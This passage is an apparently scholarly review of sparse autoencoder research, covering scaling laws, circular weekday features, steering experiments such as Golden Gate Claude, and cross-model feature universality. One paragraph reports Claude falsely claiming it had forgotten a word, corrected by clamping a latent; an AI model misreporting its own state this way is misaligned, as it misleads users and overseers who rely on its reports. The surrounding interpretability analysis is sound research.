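Here $L$ is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. The formula gives about 0.33 for a million latents and 0.27 for 16 million. For a billion, far more than in any dictionary they trained, it gives 0.23. Most of that would be the constant term, 0.19, which doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows.

The researchers had not expected this constant. They added it because it made their fits much better, and suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure. Neither the constant's existence nor its size follows from the superposition hypothesis, so this part of the otherwise successful formula was fitted to the data rather than predicted.

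Another group's paper, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (August 2024), reports exponents of 0.12 and 0.13 for vectors that represent the abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers, with 16 active latents. Gao and colleagues' formula gives 0.13 for the same number of latents. The agreement is close but may be partly luck, since the data were very different and the later fits had no constant term.

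Researchers had good reason to expect power laws without any theory of features, because they had known since 2020 that the loss of language models follows a power law as models grow. The forecasts therefore show that training autoencoders is predictable, which helps in planning expensive runs, but they would probably have succeeded whether or not networks use superposition.

Estimates of how much training data larger dictionaries need are less settled. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if each feature must appear a fixed number of times in training, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew only as $n^{0.65}$, so ten times as many latents would need about 4.5 times as much data, not ten. They noted that this trend must eventually break, because each latent would receive less and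 less data. The trend also describes the overall loss, which can level off before the autoencoder has learned rare features.

### Lower loss without better features

Templeton and colleagues described the loss as "only a proxy" for what they wanted, which was interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. When they tried a different sparsity penalty based on the tanh function, their numerical measures improved but the latents became less interpretable, and they did not know why.

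Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with a latent for every activation vector would have no error, but nobody would learn anything from it. Even at realistic sizes, larger dictionaries have lower error partly because choosing 50 latents from 16 million can convey more information than choosing 50 from a million.

A good score can be misleading even as a measure of reconstruction. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with reconstructions from their largest dictionary, as Bricken and colleagues had done with their small network. The reconstructions recovered 98.2 per cent of the predictive performance lost when the activations are deleted, but the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power.

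Gao and colleagues also measured things other than the loss, such as whether a dictionary had latents for 61 properties they expected to find. These measures generally improved as dictionaries grew. But a formula that predicts the loss does not predict which features will appear or whether a person will understand them. Many latents, especially in GPT-4, still did not have one clear meaning.

### Features with several dimensions

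Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that some features might be "feature manifolds", which vary along several dimensions at once. They did not say which features would be manifolds or what shapes those manifolds would have.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) developed a test that uses sparse autoencoders to look for features that do not break down into separate one-dimensional ones. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the months. Unlike a line from Monday to Sunday, a circle puts Sunday next to Monday. It also makes some calculations easy, since adding two days means turning two sevenths of the way around. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for this kind of arithmetic.

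After the discovery, the researchers revised the superposition hypothesis to cover features with several dimensions. The earlier remark about manifolds was too vague to count as a forecast. Circles were also less surprising because other researchers had already found them in small networks trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question whether the weekday circle is continuous. They moved activations around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how later layers and the output changed. The changes were small near each day and much larger in between. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, although a point between Wednesday and Thursday might mean late Wednesday if the circle were a continuous scale of time. A push of the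 same size along a different direction, associated with early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Activations from ordinary web pages did not fill the gaps either. Once Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of the preceding words, these activations formed seven clusters, one for each day. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that days of the week, which come in seven discrete values, may be unusually likely to give this result. They also cite work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculations.

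### Can curved features use up the dictionary?

Michaud and colleagues worried that a continuous feature could absorb a huge number of latents. Imagine points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with only one latent allowed to be active at a time. Each latent covers the arc nearest to its direction. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

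When each point on a unit circle is reconstructed from the best single latent among evenly spaced ones, the mean squared error is 0.18 with four latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24. Adding more latents to the circle would help little, but some higher-dimensional shapes can take thousands before the gains become negligible. A latent that slightly improves the reconstruction of a very common feature may then reduce the loss more than one that captures a new, rare feature.

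Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it receives $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

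With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

The total loss follows a power law in both cases, with exponent $\alpha$ in the first and $\beta$ in the second. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a straight line on the scaling plot whether extra latents represent new features or cover old ones more finely, which is the clearest reason not to count an accurate forecast of the loss as a prediction about features.

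Michaud and colleagues did not establish that real autoencoders behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests they do not. When they let an artificial feature vary in strength as well as in position on the manifold, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. Real features do vary in strength. In Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments, for example, activations moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre of the circle when a prompt was evenly split between two days. Michaud and colleagues also found few latents with almost identical directions in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2, although latents crowded along a manifold should have such directions.

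Curvature may still limit reconstruction. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 public autoencoders from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Gao and colleagues had used a single layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. At the same relative depth, the Gemma exponents were within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. But extra latents helped less in the middle layers, so one exponent does not fit the whole network.

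Zaher and colleagues estimated the local dimension and curvature of each layer's activations, then used these measurements to predict the exponents for blocks of layers left out of the fit. The predictions accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in one model and 96 per cent in the other, and did better than any formula they tried that used only a layer's depth. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, so each exponent depends heavily on two points, and the larger dictionaries had different training budgets.

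Zaher and colleagues also created 150 artificial manifolds in which dimension and curvature varied independently. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary, and flat manifolds left almost none. This suggests an explanation for the constant in Gao and colleagues' formula, since a few straight directions can only approximate a curved surface. But Zaher and colleagues could estimate that constant at only six Gemma layers, and they do not claim that the error would remain with unlimited latents.

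### The verdicts

| Result | Was it predicted? |
|---|---|
| Interpretable latents in a frontier model | A hope that came true, with large gaps in coverage |
| The frequency rule | No. Templeton and colleagues fitted it to results they already had |
| A billion live latents for a concept that appears once per billion tokens | Forecast, with no test in the later scaling studies |
| Lower loss in larger runs | Forecast and borne out, but on the basis of experience with other networks |
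| A constant error that more latents do not remove | No. Gao and colleagues added it to improve the fit |
| Circular features for days and months | Accommodated by changing the theory, after a vague suggestion in 2023 |
| Latents piling up on common manifolds | Proposed as a risk, with some evidence against it |
| Scaling exponents from the shape of the activations | Predicted for layers left out of the fit, but not published before the test |

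Nearly all the successful numerical predictions concern reconstruction, and none depends on a network having more features than neurons. The result from the Gemma layers comes closest to supporting a claim about how networks represent information. It favours the revised theory, in which some features need several dimensions, over the original one.

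## Was Golden Gate Claude a predicted result?

Most of the successful scaling forecasts concerned how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, whereas steering tests whether changing a latent changes the model's output in the way its interpretation suggests. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model described itself as the bridge. Someone could have predicted that changing a latent shifts behaviour towards its concept without predicting that the model would claim to be a bridge.

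### Finding the latent and changing it

The researchers first interpreted the latent from the texts that activate it. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones included references to similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The researchers then had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for text that clearly fits the interpretation, and strong activations scored highly. The latent also responded to the opening of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages such as Russian, Korean and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The researchers found it harder to measure whether the latent responds every time the bridge is mentioned.

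The next step was to hold, or clamp, the latent at a chosen value $v$. When the model's activations $x$ reach the middle layer, the autoencoder reconstructs them with some error. The researchers changed one latent in the reconstruction, added the original error back, and passed the result to the later layers. Everything except the changed latent cancels out, so the new activations are

$$x' = x + (v - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

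They did this at every token. For the bridge, $v$ was ten times the highest value the latent had reached on the autoencoder's training data. On text unrelated to the bridge, $f_i(x)$ is zero, so the intervention adds the same vector, $v\,d_i$, at each token.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a latent outside its normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related latents are normally active together, and they were changing only one. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, for example repeating one token indefinitely.

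The earlier example with two neurons shows how a large value can hide other features. Suppose the layer is processing DNA, with activations of $(-1, 1.73)$, and the highest normal value of the Arabic latent is 2. Clamping that latent to 2 gives $(1, 1.73)$, and an encoder applied to the new activations would give DNA a strength of 1 instead of 2. Clamping it to 20 gives $(19, 1.73)$, and the encoder would detect no DNA at all. Directions can overlap less in larger layers, but even at a cosine similarity of 0.02, clamping one feature to 100 times its maximum shifts the reading of the other by twice that maximum. Superposition is therefore a reason to expect nonsense at extreme values, although any network might fail on activations so unlike those in its training.

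Soon after publishing the paper, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the latent turned up. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that the model suggested spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it told one about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison saved another answer, with instructions for covering the bridge in melted chocolate. Willison (2024) noted on 24 May that the model seemed to have gone offline after about 24 hours.

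### Reasons to expect steering to work

Bricken and colleagues loosely predicted the general effect in a 2023 paper. They wrote that a good decomposition of a network would, among other things, let researchers "change the behavior of the network in predictable ways" by changing the values of latents. In deeper networks, they added, this could mean changing latents in one layer to influence a later one.

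The statement was conditional, and its condition nearly assumed the result. A decomposition counted as good only if researchers could interpret each latent's effects and those effects matched the texts that activate it. It was still unknown whether an autoencoder could provide such a decomposition for a large model. The team had already made a one-layer network write Arabic by clamping a latent, but in that network a latent's effect on the output is nearly linear. For deeper networks, Bricken and colleagues had only what they described as conjectures and heuristic arguments to support even the assumption that larger activations have larger effects.

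Researchers had also steered models using directions found by other means. They had long altered the output of image generators by adding and subtracting vectors. Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, did something similar with language models. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it processed new text. They made one vector by contrasting a sentence about constantly talking about weddings with its negation. Adding this vector made GPT-2 XL write about weddings in response to unrelated prompts.

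The wedding model is a close precursor of Golden Gate Claude. By the formula above, clamping an inactive latent also amounts to adding a vector, and the autoencoder supplies the direction. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work but noted that their method found directions without anyone specifying a target behaviour in advance, and that Claude 3 Sonnet was much larger than the models in most steering experiments. Someone who knew about the wedding model could have predicted bridge-related text from Claude without holding any view about superposition.

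### Casper's forecasts

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the paper appeared, the researcher Stephen Casper published a list of ten things that Anthropic's next study of sparse autoencoders might do, with a probability for each. Casper had often criticised interpretability research for producing few practical tools. His full list is on the prediction market Manifold, on the page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Four items concern editing latents to change what a model does.

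| What the paper would include | Casper's probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected latents that seem interpretable, turned up or down to test the interpretation | 95% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new bug absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Arbitrary edits, not selected by looking at latents first | 5% | No |

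The person who set up the market question decided these outcomes, and the second is debatable. Claude cannot forget a word on request, but when Templeton and colleagues asked it to, it claimed that it had. When they clamped a latent for inner conflict to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. This corrected an untruthful answer, but only on one prompt, and they did not compare the method with others. Casper had written that such a fix would be useful only if it could compete with screening the training data.

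His 95 per cent forecast was clearly correct, but he was predicting that the experiment would appear in the paper, not what it would show. He expected it to appear because similar experiments were already in the literature. The forecast is therefore evidence that the practice was well established, but little evidence about whether anyone had reason to expect the result from the superposition hypothesis. His low probabilities are just as informative, because they show that an informed observer expected a demonstration on selected examples but not a general ability to edit the model.

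Traders in the market bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten items within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025.

### Becoming the bridge

Neither Casper's list nor the 2023 list of benefits includes a model changing how it describes itself. Templeton and colleagues used an exclamation mark when they reported that the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, and they did not claim to have expected it.

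The theory predicts which concept should become more prominent, but not what role the concept will play in the model's answer. The model's description of itself as the bridge is easy to explain afterwards. The added vector is present at every token, including those where the model computes how to describe itself, and if the bridge dominates the activations at that point, the answer may well be about a bridge. But the same reasoning would also have explained a model that described itself as a visitor to the bridge or as an assistant that loved bridges, or one that gave directions to San Francisco instead of answering the question.

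Another experiment in the paper suggests that the role depends on other latents. Clamping a latent that responded to dialogue and the idea of an assistant to minus two times its maximum made the model drop its assistant persona and answer questions more like a person. To predict that the model would identify as the bridge, someone would have needed some account of how a latent like this one interacts with the bridge latent, and nobody had one.

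### Was steering an independent test?

Templeton and colleagues argued that steering tests their interpretations independently. They had interpreted each latent only from contexts where it was active, and then intervened on it in contexts where it was inactive. The effects still matched the interpretations.

This is a good argument, and the test could have failed. The autoencoder might have found a pattern that is present in the activations but that later layers don't use. A direction might have had its usual effect only in combination with others, or a different effect in each context. The linear representation hypothesis implies that adding a feature's direction should mean roughly the same thing wherever it is added. The bridge experiment supports that claim more directly than reading the texts that activate the feature could.

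The steering result depends more on the autoencoder's training than it first appears. Training makes the direction $d_i$ useful for reconstructing activations on text about the bridge, so adding $d_i$ to activations on other text makes them more like those on bridge text. As with the Arabic latent, adding a simple average of activations might have much the same effect, so steering doesn't test superposition or whether the network itself uses the autoencoder's directions.

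The researchers also selected the latents and prompts, and adjusted the strength for each latent, typically trying values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. Adjusting the strength is a small worry here, since turning up an unrelated direction seems unlikely to make the model talk about a particular bridge. Selection matters more, because a few successful examples from millions of latents cannot show how often an interpretation predicts the right effect.

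Steering a latent for addition gave a more exact result. This latent responded to the names of functions that add numbers, and even to a function that calls another function that adds, but not to functions that multiply. The researchers suspected that it represented the act of adding, and tested this by clamping it to five times its maximum while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum. The interpretation implied this specific wrong answer, while steering could also have produced a digression about arithmetic or a random wrong number.

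### The code-error latent

Templeton and colleagues examined another latent even more closely. It was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt" instead of "right", in a short Python function. It also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It responded to division by zero and invalid inputs as well. The team concluded that it represented many kinds of error in code, though probably not all of them.

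They then clamped it in three situations:

- With correct code and the latent at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message.
- With the misspelled variable and the latent at minus five times its maximum, the model gave the result that the code would have produced without the mistake.
- With the same negative value and an extra prompt symbol, which marks the start of a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling.

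The first two results are what one would expect from the interpretation. The third surprised the researchers, who also warned that it was sensitive to the exact prompt. They took it as a sign of a deep connection between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs. A more modest explanation is that the model was repeating the function, as language models often do with earlier text, and that suppressing the latent made a misspelled copy less likely. The latent has a causal role in both explanations, but only the first implies that the model set out to repair the code.

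The negative value complicates the link to the theory. An absent feature should have a strength of zero, so clamping the latent to zero would be the direct way to remove the error signal. A value of minus five times the maximum goes far beyond removal, and the theory does not define what such an activation vector should mean.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues compared latents with the older way of steering in seven cases where a latent had worked. For each case, they built a steering vector from one or two positive and negative examples. The vector worked about as well as the latent in two cases. In the other five, including those for secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, they could steer usefully only with the latent.

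This shows that a roughly relevant direction is not always enough, which makes the latents' success more impressive. But the cases all came from a list of successes for latents, and the rival method had very little data. The researchers said other methods might work as well or better with more examples. They expected the main advantage of latents to be revealing concepts nobody had thought to look for.

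In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (October 2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic looked for side effects of steering with 29 latents related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a range of steering strengths, from about −5 to 5, that could change the model's answers without badly damaging its general ability. The strength used earlier to make Claude call itself a bridge was outside this range. Steering with two latents, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, reduced several kinds of measured bias. But steering with a latent that responded to discussions of gender bias also affected a measure of age bias. The researchers concluded that the texts that activate a latent don't fully predict what steering with it will do.

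*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora, Geiger and colleagues (2025), was a much larger comparison, on two Gemma 2 models. A language model judged whether each steered answer included the intended concept, followed the user's instruction, and read fluently. An answer that failed completely on any one of these scored zero overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by methods that retrain part of the model. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Under this scoring, the chocolate recipe would score well for including the concept and poorly for following the instruction.

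*AxBench* measures usefulness, so its results don't refute the claim that latents correspond to features. A network could have a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge even if prompting were a better way to get text about bridges. But the results count against treating successful steering as special evidence for sparse autoencoders. If other methods can produce the same behaviour, often with better answers, a rival theory can also explain it.

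### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the problem lay in how researchers choose latents. They scored latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and on how recognisably they affect the output, and found that few scored highly on both. When they discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

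This is a good defence of sparse autoencoders as tools, but it weakens the argument that effects on the output independently test an interpretation. The bridge experiment was persuasive because the latent's effect on the output could be predicted from the texts that activate it. If researchers choose latents by looking at their effects, those effects no longer test the interpretation. If few latents score highly on both properties, the bridge latent may also be an unusually favourable case.

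There was a hint of this problem in the original paper. Templeton and colleagues measured how much the output changed when they switched off individual latents on two prompts. The correlation between a latent's activation and its effect was only 0.12, while an estimate that also accounted for the later layers correlated with the effect at about 0.81. A strongly active latent may therefore contribute little to a particular answer. This does not contradict the bridge result, since a latent can have little effect at its normal strength and still have a predictable effect at ten times its maximum.

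Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a direct test of how well the texts that activate a latent predict the effect of steering with it. The latents came from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce what a network's layers compute. Two of them responded to the word "green" and related contexts, and both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

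The researchers then examined which later latents each one influenced. The latent that had no effect was connected to latents for the numerical codes that computers use for colours, so they reasoned that it should matter if the question asked for such a code. When they asked for the code for green and suppressed this latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Here an interpretation led to a specific, correct prediction in a new situation. But the interpretation depended on the latent's connections to later parts of the network, and the texts that activated it had not revealed the difference on their own.

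For a broader test, they assembled ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike, only one of which would change the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. The score was

$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct latent} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
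|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and connections to later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating texts alone, the ranking was barely better than chance. The researchers had chosen the groups because their members looked alike. Activating texts would easily distinguish a latent for green from one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but they may not show which of several latents for green the model is using to answer a question. The test was also small, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary.

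### Verdict

The general effect was correctly predicted. Bricken and colleagues had said that changing latents should alter behaviour predictably, and Casper was almost certain that the next paper would include such an experiment. But much of the support for both predictions came from earlier successes with a one-layer network and with other kinds of steering vectors, so the theory deserves only part of the credit.

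Nobody appears to have forecast that the model would call itself the bridge. The theory does not specifically imply this result, and nobody changed the theory to accommodate it. The result is a vivid example of the general effect but adds little evidence. The rewritten bug was also unexpected, and its sensitivity to the prompt makes it hard to interpret.

The addition latent is better evidence than either, because its interpretation implied a particular wrong answer and the model gave that answer. Together with the bridge experiment, it supports the claim that some concepts correspond to directions with similar effects in different contexts. These results would be about as likely without superposition. The later studies show that the texts that activate a latent predict its effects much less reliably than the most famous examples suggest.

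## Was the similarity of features across models forecast, and has it held up?

Universality is the claim that different models form the same or similar features. Researchers proposed it for vision networks well before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. They can test it by looking for a latent's counterpart in a different model.

### The claim before 2023

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* whether different neural networks learn the same representations. They compared vision networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and matched neurons that were active on the same inputs. Their question doesn't count as a forecast, but most later comparisons of latents use the same matching method.

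In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In*, an essay on vision networks, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation. Olah's team already had some evidence from the early layers of vision models.

The claim predates the results from language models, so it counts as a forecast. But it left open whether all features would recur or only some, how similar two features must be to count as analogous, and whether the models had to share a design, a size or their training data. Almost any two vision networks will both detect edges, so the claim was nearly certain to hold on its loosest reading. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues later distinguished two versions. Strong universality, which is easier to refute, means that models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits.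 Weak universality means that they share underlying principles but may implement them quite differently.

Neither version follows from the superposition hypothesis. Two networks could each store thousands of features in overlapping directions without having any in common, and they could have identical features without superposition. Elhage and colleagues' definition of a feature assumed, without showing, that sufficiently large networks reliably develop the same ones.

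In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that we should expect similar features across models if models literally represent a finite, discrete set of features in superposition. They also gave a simpler reason, which is that a feature that helps one model represent a text probably helps another, and a good autoencoder should find it in both if both have it. This second argument depends on the text and the quality of the autoencoder, and would apply equally if networks had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

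### Two models with different starting weights

To test universality, Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer on the same text as the first, with the same settings but a different random seed. They then trained matching dictionaries on the two models. For each latent $i$ in the first model's main dictionary, they looked for the latent $j$ in the second model's dictionary with the most similar activations over about 41 million tokens:

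$$m_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\left(f_i^{A},\, f_j^{B}\right)$$

A correlation of 1 means the two latents rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation for the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 in the same search among neurons. The latents that the team had studied in detail had higher correlations, with 0.91 for Arabic script, 0.92 for DNA and for Hebrew, and 0.85 for base64.

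Chance cannot explain a median activation correlation of 0.72. Over so many tokens, even the best match among 4,096 unrelated latents would have a correlation close to zero. The comparison with neurons is less reliable, because each latent had eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron.

The more serious rival explanation is that the latents match because of the text the models process. A latent for Arabic script has to be active on Arabic script in any network, so two such latents will match. The output of a program that sorted tokens by script, without examining any network, would match them too. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that comparing two models with the same design and training data is only the most minimal test of universality. They argued that the matches make it less likely that the latents are artifacts of dictionary learning, but added that dictionary learning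 might consistently produce the same artifacts.

### Similar activity but different output weights

The two Arabic latents have closely matched activations but very different effects on the scores of possible next tokens. These effects, called output weights, have a correlation of only 0.23 over the whole vocabulary.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 0.3 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary are Arabic, and that both latents raise the scores of these tokens by 10. Suppose also that each latent shifts every token's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and that these shifts are unrelated in the two models. The correlation is then

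$$\frac{0.003 \times 0.997 \times 10^2}{0.003 \times 0.997 \times 10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.23$$

The latents match completely on Arabic tokens, but the other 99.7 per cent of the vocabulary hides the match. The real output weights show a similar pattern. A small group of Arabic tokens has high weights in both models, while many other tokens have small weights that seem unrelated between the two models.

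Bricken and colleagues suggested that the cloud comes from superposition. An Arabic latent's direction overlaps with those of other features, so it also affects their tokens. The overlaps differ between networks, so the side effects need not match. This is one of the few cases where superposition helps explain a cross-model result. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and they also mentioned a simpler possibility, that training does little to correct a small error in a token's score if other parts of the network already make that token very unlikely.

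The most extreme case was a pair of latents for "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated. The only output effect they shared was strongly promoting the full stop that follows the abbreviation.

For a fairer comparison, the team multiplied each latent's activation at a token by its output weight for the token that actually came next. By this measure, latents with similar activations also had similar effects. Part of that agreement is automatic, because the product is zero wherever the latent is inactive.

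### The base64 latent as a repeated prediction

Some latents recurred so reliably that Bricken and colleagues came to expect them. They had already found a base64 neuron in earlier models that used the softmax linear unit. A base64 latent then appeared so consistently in their dictionaries that they used it to check whether a training run had worked.

Each new run therefore tested a small prediction, which was much more specific than the 2020 claim because it named the feature and where to look for it. But if the latent was missing, the researchers suspected a fault in the run. This is reasonable, since training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, but it means that a missing latent could not count against universality. Judging how well the prediction did would require a count of the runs with and without the latent. Base64 is also an easy case, because it looks so unlike other text.

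The team found further matches in work by other researchers, including latents or neurons for German, French, hexadecimal numbers and prime factors. Some of the team's latents for places, such as Australia and Canada, vaguely resembled "region neurons" that Gabriel Goh and colleagues had reported in models trained on both images and text. The team found nothing clearly like the emotion neurons from the same study. These comparisons cover more varied models, but they are informal. The team had 90 dictionaries to search and no rule for what counts as a match, so they were almost certain to find some resemblances.

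### A transformer and a Mamba model

A year later, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with different designs. One, Pythia-160M, is a transformer, which can look back directly at earlier tokens. The other is a Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token. The two models were about the same size, were trained on the same text, and split it into tokens the same way.

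The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. For every Pythia latent, they found its best match among the Mamba latents across a million tokens. They also looked for matches in a second Pythia model, trained from a different seed, and in a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

| What differs between the two sets of latents | Average best-match correlation |
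|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders' training | 0.81 |
| The language model's random seed as well | 0.76 |
| The language model's design as well | 0.74 |

Changing the model's design therefore lowered the average by only 0.02. Mamba had about 590,000 candidate features, twice as many as a Pythia model, which may have raised its score slightly. The same search among neurons found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. The largest drop, from a perfect 1 to 0.81, appears even when the language model stays the same, so much of the mismatch between models may come from the autoencoders.

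The best-matched latents, with correlations near 1, usually responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the latents' complexity, the more complex ones tended to match less well, with most of their correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Latents with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. Since networks with random weights also produce single-token latents, the closest matches are the weakest evidence that two models have learned the same thing. The lower correlations for complex latents do not necessarily mean that the models differ, because two latents can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples.

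The depth at which matches occur is more informative. A latent from layer 6 of Pythia was most likely to match one from around layer 12 of Mamba, and both layers are halfway through their networks. Text alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern, because Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks do not grow more complex in later layers.

The 2020 claim covered circuits as well as features, and Wang and colleagues examined one circuit. When a token from earlier in a text appears again, language models tend to predict the token that followed it the first time. Transformers do this mainly with two connected attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Mamba has no attention heads. When the researchers altered its internal activity piece by piece, they found that it combines information about the two tokens and retrieves it when the first token reappears,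 much as a transformer does. But Mamba stores the combined information one token later than expected, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why. This fits weak universality better than the strong version.

### Comparing the arrangement of latents

Latents from different models can be active on the same tokens without having similar positions relative to the other latents in their own models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared these relative positions across models of different sizes or versions within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. It did not compare models from different families, because its method requires models that share a tokenizer.

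They first paired latents by the correlation of their activations, then removed pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation or padding, pairs with no shared keyword among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20 per cent of pairs typically remained.

The researchers could not compare the directions of paired latents one by one, because each model has its own axes and often a different number of dimensions. So they used two measures of how each model's latents are arranged overall. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards the minor dimensions of each space and measures how well linear combinations of the remaining ones correlate. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of latents in each model and correlates the two lists.

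The SVCCA similarity between latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, against 0.009 when the latents were paired at random. The RSA similarity was 0.195, against 0.0004. SVCCA allows one space to be stretched or skewed to fit the other, while RSA compares the distances between latents. The latents are therefore arranged in related ways in the two models, but the distances between them differ considerably.

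Groups of latents with related meanings were also similar across models. In one comparison of two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions had a similarity score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Most groups in the Gemma models scored well above chance, although the result for countries was not statistically significant.

The random-pairing baseline shows that the matches between latents matter, but not whether the similarity comes from the models or from the text they process. Lan and colleagues addressed this by comparing a trained Pythia model with a randomised one, and found very little similarity. But two random networks might resemble each other even if neither resembles a trained one, so comparing two random networks would show more directly how much similarity the text can produce without learning.

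The 0.70 figure covers only the minority of latents that remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues concluded only that models have some similar groups of features, alongside many latents particular to one autoencoder, and they described this result as weak universality. They also found that latents with highly correlated activations are not always arranged similarly. One set of pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

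### Two dictionaries for one model

If a model has one definite set of features and autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on that model should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights and keeping the model, the text and the order of the text the same.

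They paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. For a layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents per dictionary, 42 per cent were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 per dictionary, 30 per cent were shared.

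One might suppose that each autoencoder simply finds a different sample of the model's features. If each run found a random 42 per cent of a common pool, a latent from one run would have a 58 per cent chance of being absent from any other. The chance that it was absent from all of eight other runs would be

$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013$$

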